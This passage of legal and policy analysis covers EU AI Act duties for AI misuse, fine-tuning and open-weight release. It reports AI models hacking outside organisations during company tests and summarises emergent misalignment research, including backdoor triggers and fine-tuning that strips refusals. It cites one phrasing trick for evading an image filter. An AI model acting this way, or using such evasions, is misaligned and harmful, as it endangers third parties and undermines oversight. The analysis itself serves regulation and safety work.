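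In 2026, xAI's Grok produced nude images of people who had not consented, and the global outrage led EU lawmakers to agree on a ban, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). xAI had by then signed the chapter of the Code that names such images as an example. Signing was not enough to prevent a very predictable misuse, though this does not show that xAI broke its commitments.

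The Commission had already taken a related approach to the practices that the Act prohibited from the start, such as certain forms of manipulation. In its February 2025 guidelines, it expected providers to build safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse for these practices, even into systems meant for general use, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025).

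The new ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if its system's purpose is to make the prohibited material, or if the system could foreseeably produce that material and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer, which uses the system professionally, breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the material. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected generator for shoe adverts therefore hasn't broken the ban, although the generator's provider may have.

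Under Recital 12, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A provider that blocks the word "undress" but ignores reports that users have switched to "remove the jacket, then the shirt" would struggle to meet this standard.

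AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin-based research and advocacy group, argued in April for a ban limited to systems without adequate safeguards, partly because it feared side effects on open-source AI. The final text largely follows that approach and is easier to apply than the Code's test for systemic risk, because a regulator can enter a request and check the output.

A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge whether the ban will work, but it will probably be harder to enforce against sites like these than against xAI. Fines can go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's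 *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of their yearly sales for breaking the rules.

The first major cases may involve OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information about incidents from the summer. OpenAI's models had breached the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

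The models did the hacking themselves during the companies' own tests, so neither incident was misuse by a customer. Both are closer to loss of control than to a gang attacking hospitals. They may still be relevant to misuse, because Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the requests also covered "monitoring how models are used" (quoted from Euronews in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

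Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. If the companies were testing unreleased models, they can argue that the Act did not yet apply, regardless of how much damage the models did. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

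Article 55 gives that view some support because it names a model's development as one source of systemic risk. The Code also commits signatories to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, and the companies could reply that Article 55 binds them only once they release a model, even if the risk arose earlier. Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were a real-world setting. However, the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which does not easily fit an agent that escapes from one. The exemption would help the companies much less if the models were already on sale in the EU when the tests took place.

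## Who answers for misuse after fine-tuning or open-weight release

Under the Code of Practice, developers should plan for misuse of the models they release, but others can change a model after release. A recruitment firm might fine-tune one on old job applications, while a gang might train the same model to stop refusing criminal requests. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model. The Act doesn't specify when whoever fine-tuned the model becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties.

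### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a downstream modifier (someone other than the original provider who changes the model) becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

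In the guidelines, the Commission justifies this partly on the ground that the original provider of a systemic-risk model "cannot reasonably foresee" how a modification that large will change the systemic risk. The modifier must therefore notify the Commission and carry out its own assessment under Article 55. If the original model had no systemic risk, the modifier's duties mostly concern documentation, and cover only its own changes and training data.

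For large language models of the usual kind, the guidelines estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Take a hypothetical model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

- **Original training:** 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the Act's threshold for systemic risk.
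- **One-third threshold:** about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.
- **Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens:** 6 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^7 ≈ 2.4 × 10^19 operations.

This fine-tuning uses ten million tokens, roughly the text of 75 novels. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the modifier would have to train on a third of the original number of tokens to reach the threshold. That is 5.2 trillion tokens, about 500,000 times as many as this fine-tuning uses. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations instead, and this fine-tuning would still be more than 100,000 times too small.

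The Commission concedes that few modifications currently qualify but expects the number to grow, which is plausible. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the initial phase may have used 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1. A company that trained someone else's base model that heavily would easily exceed the threshold.

The consultation draft would also have covered a modifier whose work first pushed the combined compute above 10^25 operations, but the final rules on modifiers leave this out. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is above the systemic-risk threshold, but the second company has used less than a third of the original compute. Hacker and Holweg had welcomed the dropped rule because it would have stopped companies from avoiding Article 55 by splitting up the work.

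### What happens below the threshold

A compute threshold is easy to apply but a poor measure of what anyone can foresee. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes little compute and can greatly increase the risk of misuse, and any developer can predict that someone will try it.

The Commission's guidelines say only that the original provider cannot foresee the effects of large changes. This could be read to imply that the provider must foresee the effects of smaller ones, though the guidelines don't say so and it doesn't strictly follow. The Code also suggests this reading. Measure 5.1, as given in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with fine-tuning attacks as an example. Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test whether the safeguards withstand such attacks, and Appendix 1.3.3 lists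 "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a source of systemic risk.

To assess the risk of the hospital attack, the developer would therefore fine-tune its own model much as the gang might, then retest the model's hacking ability. If the safeguards fail, the developer can't defend the release by pointing out that the unmodified version refuses to help.

The case for holding the original provider responsible is stronger still when customers fine-tune the model through the provider's own online service. A footnote in the guidelines says that control over the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, may help decide who counts as the modifier. Such a provider keeps the weights on its own servers and can inspect the customer's data, so the Commission might treat the change as the provider's own.

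Hacker and Holweg worry that in other cases nobody will be responsible. Suppose an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech from the forum 4chan. If only original providers had duties, the organisation would not have to assess the resulting hate bot under Article 55. The original provider would not have to either, because it did not do the fine-tuning. The rules for high-risk systems would not apply to an ordinary chatbot. They conclude that some modifiers must count as providers, but a threshold as high as one-third would exempt the organisation in this example.

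The Code only partly closes the gap. The original provider has to consider in advance how others might misuse its model, but nobody has to assess the finished hate bot. The provider may also conclude that hate speech is not a systemic risk, as it might with fake sexual images. The gap is smaller for cyberattacks, which every signatory must assess.

The one-third test is only indicative, so the European Commission could still treat a smaller modification as significant. But its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", which it describes as cases above one-third. Companies will probably treat one-third as a fixed threshold.

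### Adding a test of consequences

Hacker and Holweg consider two simpler rules before proposing their own. One would treat all fine-tuning as substantial until tests showed otherwise, which suits the Act's focus on risk but would burden many small companies. The other would rely on compute alone and miss small changes with serious effects.

The proposed "compute and consequence scanning" test keeps the one-third threshold and adds a short, structured review of whom the change could harm and how. The review draws on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, likely and hard to detect they are. If the review finds a major risk, the modifier becomes a provider however little compute it used. Article 55 applies only if the change affects systemic risk. Otherwise the modifier has the lighter duties of an ordinary provider.

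Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the test, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. Retraining a model to disable its refusals would also usually make someone a provider. The test also covers some changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to a collection of documents, which might raise concern if the documents were a nuclear regulator's files but not if they were an ordinary company archive.

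Hacker and Holweg admit that their full compliance programme, which includes testing the model before and after a change, could be prohibitive for small firms. They suggest that firms which mainly adapt existing models do the review, follow a code of conduct and fill in documentation templates. They also propose an intermediate set of duties, so that a small firm making a risky change would not have to do everything a company like OpenAI must.

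This test is better than compute alone because it addresses what the law is meant to prevent. But a review on paper works only if the danger is visible in the data or the purpose. The test also does little about deliberate misuse. A gang that modifies a downloaded model for its own attacks arguably never places it on the market, so it would not become a provider under either test. The original developer is then the only company that can act in advance.

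### Who pays for the harm

The guidelines interpret only the AI Act and do not apply to liability law, so a modifier with no duties under the Act may still have to compensate people it harms. Hacker and Holweg argue that liability depends on foreseeability and on what the product was designed for. To divide it, they would run the same tests on the original and modified models:

- If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier is liable.
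- If the original also produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original provider is liable.
- If both the original and the modification contribute, the two companies may be jointly liable.

If a chatbot that assesses customers for car insurance discriminates against some of them, but the original model shows no such bias, the likely cause is the insurer's historical data. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of original models to make such comparisons easier. Anyone can already download the original of an open-weight model and make the comparison.

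The comparison is much less useful for deliberate misuse, because a model that refuses every request for malware will pass even if a little fine-tuning removes the refusals. But Hacker and Holweg also argue that providers are liable for some foreseeable misuse, citing a 1995 Ohio judgment that failing to design a product to prevent such misuse can be a design defect. On that view, a court would also have to consider how easily others could remove the safeguards and whether the provider could reasonably have made this harder.

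The revised Product Liability Directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market as a manufacturer. Member states must transpose it by December 2026. The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, but leaves harms such as defamation to national law. Hacker and Holweg want "substantial modification" to mean the same in the directive as in the AI Act. That would work well under their own test, but combined with the Commission's threshold, it would exempt almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, including those who make it dangerous.

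### When a surprise becomes foreseeable

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways its modifier did not intend. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

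The control experiments suggest that apparent intent mattered more than the code. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared. In another experiment, the model misbehaved only when a request contained a trigger phrase, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* (2026), reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

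This supports Hacker and Holweg's objection to relying on compute, since fine-tuning on 6,000 short examples takes far less than a third of the compute used to train GPT-4o. It also shows a weakness of reviewing on paper. A reviewer might well have noticed the insecure code and predicted more of it, but is very unlikely to have predicted output in favour of enslaving humanity.

Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a survey of experts before publication showed the result to be highly unexpected. They then produced the same effect with other harmful data, such as bad medical advice, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Developers can hardly keep calling the effect unexpected now that it is this easy to reproduce.

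How much a published finding changes what is foreseeable depends on how precisely a developer has to foresee the harm. A developer still can't predict which customer's data will cause which bad answer, but it now knows that narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects, and it can test for them. Under the Code, literature reviews are one way to gather information about a risk (Measure 3.1), and signatories must update their report on a model if new developments materially undermine their reasons for considering its risks acceptable (Measure 7.6). A published finding that undermines those reasons to that degree would therefore require an update.

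In a roughly parallel case in 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions, although software generated them automatically. Hacker and Holweg describe Google's duty as preventing further harm once it knew of the problem. A complaint about a particular suggestion is much more specific than a research paper, so the paper alone probably creates only a duty to test.

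Meeting such a duty need not take much effort. Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern inside OpenAI's models that helped to predict the effect, and they largely reversed the effect by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. The less effort a precaution takes, the harder it is for a company that offers fine-tuning to justify leaving it out. A small modifier could at least ask the model the same questions, on topics unrelated to the fine-tuning, before and after fine-tuning it.

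### When the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone fine-tune it without the developer's help or knowledge. The Act exempts developers of some open-source models from certain documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative. Developers of open-source models with systemic risk must still meet every obligation, including those in Article 55, as the European Commission confirms in its FAQ.

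A developer that uploads its model's weights to someone else's website remains the provider. However, under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer makes its model available only outside the EU and clearly rules out its distribution and use in the EU, a company that still builds it into a product for the EU market should count as the model's provider. A European start-up could then be responsible for assessing a model it didn't train.

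The Code treats a model's release strategy as a possible source of systemic risk, though it doesn't forbid publishing the weights. Safeguards must suit the release strategy, and one example is withholding the weights at first. Once the weights are published, a filter on the developer's own website does little to prevent misuse, because people can run the model without it.

The developer's duty to protect the weights from theft ends once it publishes them, because anyone can then download them. The duty also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public. In both cases, the developer must still assess the risks before release.

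OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025 by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and for hacking, it used security competition problems. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

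This is close to what the Code requires, and it shows that a developer can examine misuse by people it has no contact with. But OpenAI chose the risk level and ran the tests itself, and a determined attacker may later have better methods. The result is also weak evidence about stronger open models released since.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, 2025) tried to make the model itself harder to misuse. The study trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This resistance was more than ten times better than that of earlier methods that add protection after training, and the filtering caused no observed loss of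 unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

Filtering is therefore a useful precaution against one kind of misuse. It is probably harder to apply to hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The study also makes it harder for developers to claim they can do nothing about what happens after release. However, success at 6.9 billion parameters doesn't show that the method works as well for the largest models.

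### The case for open release

Defenders of open release argue that regulators should count only marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds beyond what people can already do with search engines, existing software and other models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) set out how to assess this. An analyst identifies the threat, examines existing risk and defences, and then assesses how much risk the open model adds and how easily society could defend against that added risk. They found that most earlier misuse studies had skipped some of these steps.

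The argument fits the Act fairly well, since a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, but the argument doesn't always support release. Kapoor and colleagues thought that open models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images, but little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. The second judgement is out of date, because models have become much better at hacking since 2024.

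Marginal risk also depends on what a model is compared with. If each developer compares its model only with the best one already public, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous. The Code's exemption from security duties has a similar weakness, because when one developer publishes a model, the Code requires less protection for other developers' models.

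Open release also has benefits. Outside researchers can inspect an open model and repeat experiments such as those on emergent misalignment. A small company can build a CV screener on its own servers without sending applicants' data to a large competitor or depending on that competitor's prices. The Act gives research, innovation and economic growth as reasons for its open-source exemptions.

The defenders' point about control is harder to assess. A developer can't monitor, repair or take back private copies of its model, and it seems unfair to hold it responsible for everything that strangers do with them. The Commission can't delete these copies either, although it can now restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

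The developer of an open-weight model can't control copies after release, which is a good reason not to expect it to police each one. This is a weaker excuse for a poor assessment before release, because the developer chose to give up control and knew it could not get it back. The Code's safety margin already has to allow for later improvements in capability and for people disabling safeguards. The margin should be wider for an open-weight model, since the developer can't correct a mistake in copies that others already have.
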